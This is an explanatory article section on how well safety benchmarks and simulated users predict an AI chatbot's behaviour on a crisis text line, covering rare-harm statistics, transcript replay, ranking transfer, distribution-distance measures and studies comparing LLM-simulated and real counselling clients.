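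Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews of other products and tested them on clothing reviews. Those trained on more distant products made more errors, as the theory predicted. The bound therefore gives some reason to prefer a benchmark closer to deployment, but it can't give a failure rate that a crisis service could rely on.

### Harms too rare to appear in the test

Even a benchmark of conversations drawn at random from deployment can miss a rare harm. If a system causes harm in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate after n conversations without harm. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. Drug regulators rely on it when nobody in a clinical trial has had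 a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

If a model has no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a month could have up to 1,000 harmful ones. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown rate. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the two-sided version runs from zero to about 0.12%, so the trials can't show whether the harm never happens or happens to hundreds of people a month.

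Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean replies reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of this size are good evidence about common harms, and objects to critics who dismiss them altogether.

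The calculations require roughly independent trials, but many synthetic conversations are not independent of each other. Li and colleagues' 50 patients were very similar, so good replies to them would have been less reassuring than good replies to 50 different people.

Synthetic tests have an advantage here because testers can add dangerous cases freely. Suppose that high-risk callers make up 1% of a line's conversations and that a system completes 3,000 simulated high-risk conversations without a harmful reply. The upper limit for harm is then 0.1% of high-risk conversations, or one in 100,000 of all conversations on the line. A random sample would need about 300,000 conversations to support the same limit. But the calculation assumes that simulated callers cause failures as often as real ones, which is in doubt.

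Another approach is to estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, even when a single try usually produces a safe one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added prompts, so they could extrapolate to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so it accounts for the difference in scale but not for unrealistic test prompts.

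### The next message depends on the last reply

The reweighting method in *Importance Sampling is All You Need* rests on the premise that, for a given model and scoring rule, average performance depends only on the distribution of prompts. In a conversation, the model helps to create that distribution. For a user's first two messages, u₁ and u₂, and a model's reply between them, a₁:

P(u₁, a₁, u₂) = P(u₁) × P(a₁ | u₁) × P(u₂ | u₁, a₁)

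The model determines the middle factor, so replacing the model changes which second messages arrive, even if the same people use the service. For example, one model asks a texter whether they are alone, and the texter says they are standing on a bridge. Another model suggests a breathing exercise, and the same texter replies "ok thanks" and leaves. A transcript recorded with the first model therefore doesn't show the conversation the second would have had.

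Weighting each old transcript by how much more likely the new model was than the old one to write the recorded replies would shrink the effective sample to almost nothing, because two models hardly ever write the same paragraph. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) therefore separates static tests, in which the model's replies don't affect later turns, from interactive tests, in which they do.

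In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how reusing a transcript affects whether a model passes. Their benchmark has 490 scenarios in which a simulated user gradually reveals or changes requirements, for example by adding features to a simple spreadsheet until it becomes a major software project. They selected cases in which one model passed and another failed after each had its own conversation with the simulated user. When they gave the failing model the passing model's conversation and scored only its final reply, it passed 62.5% of the time. When they reused only the user's messages and the failing model wrote all its own replies, it passed 45.8% of the time.

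The effect also worked in reverse. Models that had passed failed 60.4% of the time when given a failing model's whole conversation, and 54.2% of the time when given only the user's messages from that conversation. When a model was given a conversation from its own earlier run, the verdict changed in at most 3.6% of cases.

These percentages come from cases that Chen and colleagues chose because the two models had different results, so a typical verdict would change less often. On 200 matched cases, the overall pass rate was 36.5% with a live simulator, 35.0% with replayed user messages and 32.5% when only the last reply was new. The average can therefore change little even when individual verdicts change. The scenarios concern everyday planning and technical help, and a language model plays the user, so the size of the effect in crisis conversations is unknown.

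Reused transcripts can also make a model look better than it is. In *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that operate software tools, the model sees correct earlier replies before each turn. The paper warns that the model may copy their style or learn from them which actions belong together, which would inflate its scores on later turns. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses replay for the narrower purpose of testing how a model's own earlier replies affect its final answer. The experiment keeps the user's messages fixed and explicitly excludes any effect of users adapting to what the model wrote. In counselling, that effect may be the most important one, because a clumsy reply can stop someone from disclosing anything in their next message.

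Fixed transcripts make comparison fairer in one respect. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, gives every model the same conversation history and scores only the last reply. This avoids a problem that arises when testers replay a user's messages one by one, where the user's next message may not fit what the model just said.

Replay can also be nearly as informative as live conversation. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compares the two for systems that interpret between languages. Only 4 of 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, all with higher scores in live conversation, and replay cost much less. An interpreter passes on what other people say, so it probably has less influence on the next message than a counsellor does.

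The largest test on real conversations is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. To isolate the effect of old transcripts, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations recorded with GPT-5.2 and others recorded with GPT-5.4 itself. For each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the rates in the two sets differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Larger forecasting errors came mainly from mismatches between the test environment and the real product.

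This is good evidence that old transcripts can work for the next reply when the two models are closely related. It doesn't show that they work for a whole conversation or for a model with a very different manner. Williams and colleagues describe their method as a single-turn approximation, but report that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve results in preliminary experiments.

### Scores and rankings

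Choosing between models requires only a correct ranking, and rankings often carry over when scores do not. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* discusses a study in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, by following the original procedure. Models scored about 11% to 14% lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a similar pattern on satellite images, wildlife photographs and several other datasets. Accuracy on new data often differed from accuracy on the original data. But when the two were plotted against each other after a standard rescaling, the models fell close to a straight line, so a model that did better than another on the original data usually did better on the new data too.

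Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In a tumour detection task, models with 95% accuracy on tissue samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. In *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026), which covers images from swallowed capsule cameras, the model ranking on one dataset closely matched the ranking on a second but only weakly matched the ranking on a third, and one model moved from eighth place to second. The result of a check against one hospital or crisis line may therefore not hold for another.

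*SHELF* (2026) ranks 24 models by how well they identify the subjects of books, using a synthetic benchmark and two natural collections. The synthetic ranking was similar to both natural rankings, but the natural rankings were more similar to each other (a correlation of 0.958). In an earlier comparison with fewer models, the synthetic benchmark's rank correlations with the two collections were 0.877 and 0.777. These results are weak evidence about synthetic benchmarks for counselling, because assigning subjects to books involves no user who reacts to the model.

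The invented crisis line shows how a ranking can reverse. Suppose a second model fails on 5% of explicit messages and 8% of indirect ones. Its failure rate is 5.6% on the benchmark, worse than the first model's 4.6%, but 7.7% in deployment, better than the first model's 13.7%. If one model had the lower failure rate on both kinds of message, it would rank first under any mix of the two, so there is good reason to publish results for each kind separately.

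Rankings are also unreliable when models have similar failure rates. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the real differences between successive models were smaller than the forecasting error. A charity deciding whether to use any model on its helpline also needs to know the failure rates, because even the best-ranked model may be too dangerous to use.

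## Measuring the distance between benchmark and deployment conversations

Anyone who wants to reweight a benchmark, or pick the one closest to their own service, has to compare its conversations with real ones. Reading a few of each will reveal obvious differences, but another team can't check the reader's impression, so researchers calculate how far apart the two sets are. Many of their measures are divergences, which are zero when two distributions are identical and positive when they differ.

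### From conversations to frequencies

To make this comparison, the charity with the text line would first draw a random sample of its own conversations and another of the benchmark's. The sample of its own conversations should include nights, weekends and holidays, or the result will hold only for office hours.

Next, the charity chooses whether to compare whole transcripts, only the texters' messages, or written descriptions of what texters do, such as whether they answer questions or change the subject. A language model then converts each text into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

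A clustering program pools the embeddings from both samples and sorts them into groups, or clusters. A common method, k-means, places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings and assigns each text to the nearest one. The charity then calculates the share of each sample in each cluster, which gives it two lists of frequencies to compare.

Two people almost never write the same conversation word for word, so without clustering, nearly every real conversation would have a frequency of zero in the benchmark. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) used this procedure to measure how closely text from a language model resembles text written by people. It covered web pages, news and stories, but the same steps apply to conversations.

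### Six measures on one example

Imagine that texters on the line behave in three ways, and that the charity has found these invented frequencies:

| Behaviour | Real conversations | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Asks openly for help | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hints at the problem | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Rejects advice | 0.2 | 0 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the real frequencies P to the benchmark frequencies Q is

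KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

where the sum runs over the behaviours i. With the real frequencies first, this is forward KL. It averages, over real conversations, the logarithm of how many times more common each behaviour is in reality than in the benchmark. For rejecting advice, the formula divides 0.2 by zero, so forward KL is infinite. In words, a fifth of real texters do something that never happens in the benchmark.

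Analysts usually avoid infinite results by smoothing, which means adding a small amount to the count in every cluster. If each sample has 100 conversations and the charity adds one to every count, forward KL becomes 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With 1,000 conversations in each sample, it becomes 0.95 nats, even though the percentages before smoothing are the same. A smoothed value is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the sample size and the amount added.

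Backward KL swaps the two sets and averages over benchmark conversations. It is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.29 nats. Since e to the power 0.29 is about 1.34, the typical benchmark conversation shows a behaviour that is about a third more common in the benchmark than on the line, because the benchmark has too many open requests. Rejecting advice adds nothing to the sum because no benchmark conversation contains it. If the benchmark still left out that behaviour but had the other two in the same ratio as on the line, backward KL would be only 0.22 nats.

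Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each set with an even mixture of the two, which here has frequencies of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. The KL divergence from the real frequencies to the mixture is 0.06 nats, and from the benchmark frequencies it is 0.12. JS divergence is the average, about 0.09 nats. It is never infinite, because the mixture includes every behaviour found in either set, and it reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.693, when the sets share no behaviours. If someone draws a conversation at random from a pool with equal numbers of real and benchmark conversations, knowing its behaviour provides, on average, 0.09 of the 0.693 nats needed to identify which set it came from. By this measure, the two sets overlap substantially, even though the benchmark has no one who rejects advice.

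MAUVE uses every possible mixture of the two sets instead of only the even one. For each mixture, Pillutla and colleagues calculate one error for text that a model produces too often and another for human text that it fails to cover. They rescale the two errors, plot them as a curve, and take the area under it. Unlike a divergence, MAUVE is 1 when the sets are identical and close to 0 when they are very different. In the example, it is about 0.69 with a scaling constant of 5. The value depends on this constant, so scores from two studies are comparable only if their settings match.

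MAUVE's extra complexity may be unnecessary. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) compared several measures with human ratings of text from eight versions of GPT-2, an early language model. MAUVE agreed well with the ratings, but mainly because of its clustering step. Backward KL and JS divergence, calculated on the same kind of clusters, did slightly better.

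Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't need clusters. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the average scores of two sets that any function from a restricted family can produce. In practice, the analyst chooses a kernel, a formula that rates the similarity of any two conversations, and calculates

MMD² = average similarity within the real set + average similarity within the benchmark − 2 × average similarity between the sets

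*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the formula for samples, which leaves out each item's similarity to itself. If the kernel in the example is 1 for pairs of conversations with the same behaviour and 0 otherwise, the averages are 0.38, 0.68 and 0.46, so MMD² is 0.14. The surplus of open requests accounts for 0.09 of this and the missing behaviour for 0.04. Because the formula squares the differences, a rare behaviour hardly affects the result.

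A distance calculated from samples is almost never zero, so the charity also needs to know how large it could be by chance. The usual approach, described in *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025), is to compare the distance with a threshold that depends on the sample sizes. One way to set the threshold is to shuffle the labels "real" and "benchmark" many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the true labels give a larger distance than 95% of the shuffles, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (2008) reports that calculating MMD takes time proportional to the square of the sample size, and that MMD worked well on small samples with many features.

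The last measure, the classifier two-sample test, is the easiest to explain to an outsider. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label the items in each set by source, shuffle them together, train a classifier on one part and measure how often it correctly identifies the source of the rest. If the two sets come from the same distribution, accuracy should be near 50%. In the example, a classifier given only the behaviour is most accurate when it labels open requests "benchmark" and everything else "real". It is then right on 80% of benchmark conversations and 50% of real ones, or 65% overall.

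If the charity has 400 conversations of each kind and keeps half of them for testing, an accuracy above about 54% would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy were 55%, the charity would have only a 64% chance of detecting the difference, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes these tests as unsuitable for small datasets because the data used for training can't also count towards the result. Classifier tests can still do better than MMD. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab used 216 test items to distinguish conference papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning, a small neural network detected the difference in every trial, while standard MMD detected it in 91% of trials and a faster version in 26%.

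| Measure | Result in the example | Most sensitive to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Infinite without smoothing | Real behaviour that the benchmark lacks | Depends heavily on smoothing |
| Backward KL | 0.29 nats | Behaviour that the benchmark invents or exaggerates | Can be low when real behaviour is missing |
| JS divergence | 0.09 nats, out of 0.693 | Both kinds of difference | Doesn't separate them |
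| MAUVE | 0.69, where 1 is identical | Both kinds of difference | Changes with the scaling constant |
| MMD² | 0.14 | Differences that the chosen kernel reflects | Units are hard to interpret |
| Classifier accuracy | 65%, where 50% is guessing | Any difference that the classifier can learn | A trivial difference can produce a high score |

The last weakness matters when models write the benchmark conversations. If every benchmark message ends with a full stop and most real ones don't, a classifier may tell them apart with 95% accuracy from punctuation alone. That difference probably doesn't affect whether a system responds safely. The charity can check for this problem by looking at the conversations the classifier labelled with the highest confidence and the features it used.

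### What the clusters leave out

Clusters that are too broad make a benchmark look more realistic than it is. If the charity's program puts hinting and rejecting advice in one cluster, the real frequencies become 0.5 and 0.5, and the benchmark's become 0.8 and 0.2. Forward KL falls from infinity to 0.22 nats, and JS divergence from 0.09 to 0.05. The benchmark still has nobody who rejects advice, but the calculation no longer reflects this. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) calls this effect a "bias of optimism". Pimentel and colleagues prove that the KL between clusters is never larger than the KL between the full texts, because it ignores all differences inside a cluster.

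Embeddings also leave out some features of a text. Pimentel and colleagues used half of 5,000 human-written texts as a reference and altered the other half in various ways. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed the measured distance. By the cluster-based measures, the texts without articles were closer to the reference than fluent text from the largest GPT-2 model. Cutting each text to a third of its length had a larger effect, and shuffling the words or removing all common function words had a very large one.

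They also found that, with many clusters, a text's cluster was a good guide to whether the text was positive or negative, but a poor guide to its author or topic unless they had built the clusters from texts that differed mainly in those ways. They used English text and older embedding models, so a current model might do better. But anyone measuring a crisis benchmark should be wary, because missing words and broken grammar may be what distinguishes a frightened person's messages from a scriptwriter's. The charity could count such features directly and report them beside the distance.

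### Simulated users and real users of a chatbot

The most detailed application to conversations so far is by Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They tested 24 user simulators. Twenty-two were general-purpose models given instructions, and two were trained specifically for the role.

The real conversations came from WildChat, a collection of about a million. People got free access to OpenAI's models through a website and in return agreed to let researchers use what they typed. Mehri and colleagues sampled 5,000 English conversations in which the user wanted code and 5,000 in which the user wanted a piece of writing. A model summarised each user's goal, and every simulator used these goals to hold its own conversations. The simulators' instructions said that users make typos, find typing an effort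 and should reveal information gradually.

Another model then described the user's behaviour in each conversation under six facets. Four covered how the user makes requests, responds to the assistant, gives background and writes stylistically. The other two were standard classifications of what each message does, such as thanking or refusing. The descriptions left out the subject of the conversation. Mehri and colleagues embedded the descriptions, grouped them into 500 clusters and calculated the divergences.

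As a baseline, they also compared the real conversations with a second set of real ones, matching each one with another user's conversation that had a similar goal. The JS divergence was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. A perfect simulator could be expected to score about the same. Much of this divergence is probably sampling error. If two random samples of n conversations from the same population are sorted into k clusters, the expected JS divergence is roughly (k − 1) / 4n, provided that most clusters contain several conversations. With 500 clusters and 5,000 conversations in each sample, that is 0.025.

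The best general-purpose simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a JS divergence of 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing, about 9 and 23 times the floor. The table compares it with three other simulators and also shows Mehri and colleagues' results from embedding the raw conversations instead of the descriptions.

| Compared with real users | Coding, behaviour | Writing, behaviour | Coding, raw text | Writing, raw text |
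|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 | not given | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 | 0.059 | 0.319 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 | 0.054 | 0.282 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 | 0.042 | 0.345 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 | 0.170 | 0.361 |

Most simulators look close to real users in coding conversations when the distance is measured on raw text. Claude Haiku 4.5 even scores closer than Gemini, although its behaviour was much further from that of real users. Mehri and colleagues attribute the low distances to shared words and meanings, which is plausible because each simulator had a goal taken from a real conversation and so wrote about the same subject. Raw text could also make synthetic crisis conversations look too realistic, since a simulator told to discuss a bereavement will use the right vocabulary whether or not it behaves like a bereaved person.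 On writing tasks, the raw-text measure showed more of the gap.

UserLM-8b, one of the two specially trained simulators, had the smallest gap for writing. But its training data came from WildChat and overlapped with the conversations used in the test, so Mehri and colleagues advise caution about its result.

The differences were greatest in style and in what each message did. Gemini's JS divergence was 0.126 for coding requests but 0.550 for communication style. Gemini was friendlier and said thank you more often than real users, and it rarely reproduced their terse commands. A crisis benchmark with a similarly polite simulator would have too few texters who answer in one word or not at all.

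Every feature needs its own floor, which is the divergence between two sets of real conversations. When Mehri and colleagues classified messages by a fixed list of acts, such as informing, agreeing or saying goodbye, the floor for coding conversations was 0.321. UserLM-8b's divergence of 0.505 on this facet looks much worse without that comparison.

Several checks support the method. Fifteen graduate students looked at sets of three behaviour descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Changing the embedding model, the clustering method or the number of clusters (from 50 to 2,000) left the ranking of simulators much the same, with rank correlations of at least 0.80. However, all of these checks depend on one language model having described the conversations accurately.

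A simple classifier trained on the embeddings could distinguish simulated users from real ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy. For Gemini on coding, the accuracy was 96.4%, which is possible only if the JS divergence between the unclustered embeddings is at least 0.54 nats. That is more than twice the 0.246 nats measured after clustering, so even 500 clusters concealed much of the difference.

The paper's KL values are harder to use. For any two distributions, JS divergence can't exceed a quarter of the sum of forward and backward KL. For GPT-5.4 on coding, the two KL values are 0.261 and 0.265, so JS should be at most 0.13, but the paper gives 0.248. Smoothing probably reduced the KL values much more than the JS values. Comparisons between simulators on the same measure are still informative, but the size of the KL values isn't.

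Using several simulators is a partial remedy. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the gap for coding fell from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing helped most when the two models behaved differently, but many pairs behaved alike. In 30% of comparisons between simulators, the JS divergence was below 0.10, so the simulators in most of these pairs were much closer to each other than to real users. A benchmark maker who gets the same result with a second simulator may therefore have repeated the first one's mistakes.

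Some of the measured gap may not come from the simulators. The real users talked to ChatGPT or GPT-4, while the simulators talked to a Qwen model, and people adjust to the assistant they're using. The floor doesn't correct for this, because both sets of real users talked to OpenAI's assistants. The summaries of users' goals also left out context that a real user would have had. WildChat's users probably included unusually many software developers, and the tasks were coding and writing. A related project, PSI-Bench, evaluates simulated patients with depression.

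### Real users at different times and places

Real conversations also differ from one another, so a benchmark that matches one group of users may not match another. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured these differences in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a procedure they named LENS. They took the first message from English WildChat conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024, and compared groups of these messages in 192 settings. The groups came from different periods in 64 settings, different kinds of user in 56 and different places in 72. They classified users by how early they started using the service and how many messages they sent per day.

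They then tested whether the differences affected models. They trained three small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 sets of messages, 81 models in all. Each model answered messages from a different period, kind of user or place than those it was trained on. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from an "oracle", the same base model trained on messages like those in the test, and judged which was better.

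| Difference between training and test messages | Average MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Kind of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The real-to-real baseline in this study is the MAUVE of 0.96 for random samples, which is a ceiling because higher values mean more similarity. Messages from different periods scored well below it, and similarity fell as the gap in time grew. Seegmiller and Preum read a small sample and found that later messages tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions. Messages from different places had almost nothing in common by this measure.

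Some of the distance between places may come from stray non-English messages, since one of the Paris examples is in French even though the researchers kept only messages classified as English. A few heavy users could also make one place look unusual, because heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly. The differences also depended on the measure used. They barely showed up in perplexity, which reflects how poorly a model predicts the new messages and was close to its value for random samples.

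The results give only limited support for using distance to predict harm to performance. Within each type of comparison, larger distances often went with more losses. For example, the model trained on messages from Tokyo lost 77% of comparisons on messages from California, where MAUVE was 0.54, while the average loss rate for different places was 88%. But different kinds of user had the highest average similarity of the three types and still had a loss rate of 87%, almost twice the rate for different times.

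Part of that contrast comes from the design. In the comparisons over time, the oracle's training data covered all months up to the test, including the period that supplied the other model's data. In the other comparisons, the two models' training data came from separate groups. The extreme results are also surprising because both models in each pair started from the same base, and researchers should replicate them before relying on their exact size.

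LENS measures the shift between training and deployment, whereas benchmark users want to know the shift between test and deployment. A loss to the oracle shows that better-matched training data would have helped, but not that the model's answers were bad or that a benchmark would have predicted the wrong score. The messages are also from 2023 and 2024, and the models are much smaller than those behind today's leading chatbots. The study gives stronger evidence that real users differ than it does about how much that difference would hurt a large current model's performance.

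### What to report with a distance

A JS divergence of 0.1 means little by itself. It could be four times the divergence between two real samples or less than a third of it, depending on the features. A report should therefore also give the divergence between two real samples, calculated with the same sample sizes, features and number of clusters. For the charity, with 400 conversations in each sample, 500 clusters would leave most clusters nearly empty. With 20 clusters, sampling error alone would produce a divergence of about 0.012, but such broad clusters could hide a missing behaviour. Trying several numbers of clusters would help, as would reading some conversations from each cluster where one of the sets is scarce.

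The report should also say which messages and behaviours the analyst compared, which embedding model they used and how much smoothing they applied. In Mehri and colleagues' results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on coding, comparing only raw text would support the opposite conclusion from comparing only behaviour. A service can protect privacy while doing this work by running open models on its own machines. It could then publish the share of conversations in each cluster without publishing any messages. Describing the behaviour in one set of conversations took Mehri and colleagues about two hours on four high-end graphics processors.

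An overall distance can hide a poor match for a small group, so results by subgroup are important. A crisis line might report separately on teenagers, people writing in a second language and callers at high risk. Sampling error adds more to the distance when groups are small. With 40 high-risk conversations in each sample and 20 clusters, it would produce a JS divergence of roughly 0.12 on its own, and the crisis line might have to combine several months of data to get a useful result. It should also repeat the comparison at intervals, since the LENS results suggest that even a good match will get worse as users and their habits change.

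A small distance doesn't show that a benchmark's scores will carry over to deployment. Suppose 1% of real texters have already taken an overdose, the benchmark has no such cases, and the two sets are otherwise identical. The JS divergence is about 0.0035 nats, well below both of Mehri and colleagues' floors, yet a system could fail every texter who has taken an overdose and still get a perfect score on the benchmark.

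The measures also can't detect concept shift, as with the message about counting out pills, because they compare only what users write, not what a good answer would be. A simulator that behaves realistically with one assistant may also become unrealistic with an assistant that asks harder questions, so a small distance measured with the first doesn't show that the simulator is realistic with the second.

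A benchmark can be useful even when the distance is large, because test designers may add dangerous cases on purpose. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish these deliberate differences from mistakes. To find out whether distance affects scores, researchers have to test the same assistant with simulators at different distances and with real people. Mehri and colleagues did not do this, but real people did carry out the same tasks for the User-Sim Index, another measure of how realistic simulated users are.

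## Comparing LLM-written counselling sessions with real transcripts

Mehri and colleagues measured how much simulated users differed from real ones when asking for code or writing. Researchers who have made similar comparisons for counselling generally find that clients written by language models explain themselves too well and recover too quickly.

An invented example shows how this could affect a safety test. A counsellor on a text line asks a recently divorced father why he is texting tonight. In the synthetic version he answers, "I've been overwhelmed since my divorce in March. I barely sleep, I feel I've failed my children, and sometimes I think they'd be better off without me." The counsellor asks whether anyone could be with him this evening. "That's a really good idea," he writes. "I'll call my sister. I already feel more hopeful."

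In a more realistic version, he answers "cant sleep". The counsellor asks how long, and he writes "dunno. march". When the counsellor asks what happened in March, he ignores the question and says the kids are at their mum's. A minute later he adds "better there tbh". The counsellor suggests calling someone, and he writes "its late".

The synthetic version includes the sign of danger in the first message, whereas in the other version the chatbot has to notice the phrase "better there" and ask what he means.

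### Five measures of a simulated patient

In *PSI-Bench* (2026), Hoang, Mehri and colleagues compared simulated and human patients with depression. They started with 1,398 human conversations, each with a profile of the patient's situation and symptoms. Seven language models then played these patients for up to 16 turns, with another model as the counsellor.

Each of the seven models simulated patients under two frameworks. Patient-Ψ builds a map of the patient's beliefs, emotions and behaviour from the human conversation. Roleplay-doh turns experts' feedback into rules, which the model uses to check and revise its replies. Hoang and colleagues compared the resulting 14 simulators with the human patients on five dimensions.

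| Dimension | How they measured it | Human patients | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | A model labels each message as stuck in the problem, starting to reflect, changed, or filler | More than 40% still stuck throughout the 16 turns | Move on quickly, by about turn 3 |
| Emotional tone | A model labels each message negative, neutral or positive | Mixed, with 30–50% neutral at any turn | Negative at first, with positive messages rising by turn 4; hardly any neutral |
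| Variety of vocabulary | Average length of a run of words before too many repeat | Mean 66, standard deviation 24 | Means from 58 to 118, standard deviations from 7 to 10 |
| Length | Words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Signs of depression | Share of messages with an absolute word ("always"), a low-mood word or a hesitation | 34% | About 50% to 93% |

The figures for signs of depression mostly reflect the difference in message length. Human patients used 23.6 words signalling depression per 1,000. If those words were scattered at random, about 35% of 18-word messages would contain at least one, and the observed share was 34%. The wordiest simulator used only 6.6 per 1,000 but wrote 319 words at a time, so random scatter would put at least one in about 88% of its messages, and the observed share was 90%. Length does not explain why every simulator used these words at a lower rate than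 the human patients did.

The simulated patients also varied less than human patients in how diverse their vocabulary was. Some of the greater spread among human patients is probably noise, because vocabulary measures are less stable on short texts, and some may come from mixing typed chats with transcribed speech. But the human standard deviation is more than twice that of any simulator. A benchmark with 100 simulated patients may therefore contain much less variety than one would expect from 100 patients.

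Hoang and colleagues combined the five dimensions into a score out of 100 for similarity to the human patients. The best simulator, Llama 3.1 8B with Patient-Ψ, scored 61.8, and the worst, gpt-oss-120b with Roleplay-doh, scored 33.3. Patient-Ψ scored higher than Roleplay-doh for six of the seven models, and its average advantage across all seven was about 8 points. In three of four comparisons within a model family, the smaller model scored 3 to 6 points higher than the larger one.

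The paper's scores don't support its conclusion that the framework matters more than the choice of model. The best and worst models were 15 points apart within Patient-Ψ and 22 points apart within Roleplay-doh. Benchmark makers should therefore test several models as well as several frameworks, and shouldn't assume that the newest or largest model will make the most realistic patient. The scores understate how much the simulators differ from human patients, because they leave out neutral and filler messages, which all the simulators lacked.

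To check a ranking of patient simulators, Hoang and colleagues showed twenty mental health professionals pairs of simulated conversations and asked which patient seemed more real. The majority preferred the higher-ranked simulator about 92% of the time, and agreement beyond chance was .82. Individual professionals agreed with each other much less, at .43.

This is good evidence that the benchmark can separate clearly better simulators from clearly worse ones. However, the simulators in each pair were at least four ranks apart, and the professionals saw only three messages from each patient, which was enough to judge length and style but not whether a patient recovered too quickly over 16 turns.

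### When clients tell their story

*CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) compares when clients disclose information in four synthetic datasets and three collected from people. The synthetic conversations averaged 6 to 18 turns, while those collected from people averaged 36 to 38.

Qi and Inaba divided each conversation into five equal stages and measured the client's messages in each. In KokoroChat, a Japanese dataset in which trained counsellors play both counsellor and client, clients began with short messages, wrote more as the session went on, and wrote less once the counsellor was summarising and advising. Synthetic clients generally wrote most at the start. They also gave fewer short answers, asked for advice more often and expressed more positive emotion.

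PsyDial-D4, one of the datasets collected from people, consists of hour-long online sessions, but a language model generated the clients' lines to protect their privacy. The conversations averaged 38 turns, yet the clients behaved much like those in the fully synthetic datasets, so a long session is evidently not enough to make a client realistic. Datasets such as Psych8k and MentalChat16K, in which a model rewrote real sessions, may have the same problem.

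In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026), Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht had student counsellors talk either to other students playing clients (64 conversations) or to a language model playing clients from the same case studies (74 conversations). Explaining and clarifying the problem took up 59% of the human clients' sentences and 45% of the model's, while solutions took up 11% of the human clients' sentences and 18% of the model's. Both kinds of client were playing a part, so role-playing alone can't explain the difference.

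The counsellors also behaved differently, using 23% of their sentences to steer the conversation with human clients but 12% with the model. This fits the idea that simulated clients are easier to manage, although the two groups included different students and used different chat platforms. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, is also old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current simulators.

### Emotional arcs

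In *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked emotion through sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts. They collected 76 sessions from video-sharing sites and kept the 58 that dealt with anxiety, self-esteem or relationships, the three most common problems. They drew ten samples of 58 synthetic sessions each from Cactus, matched by type of problem.

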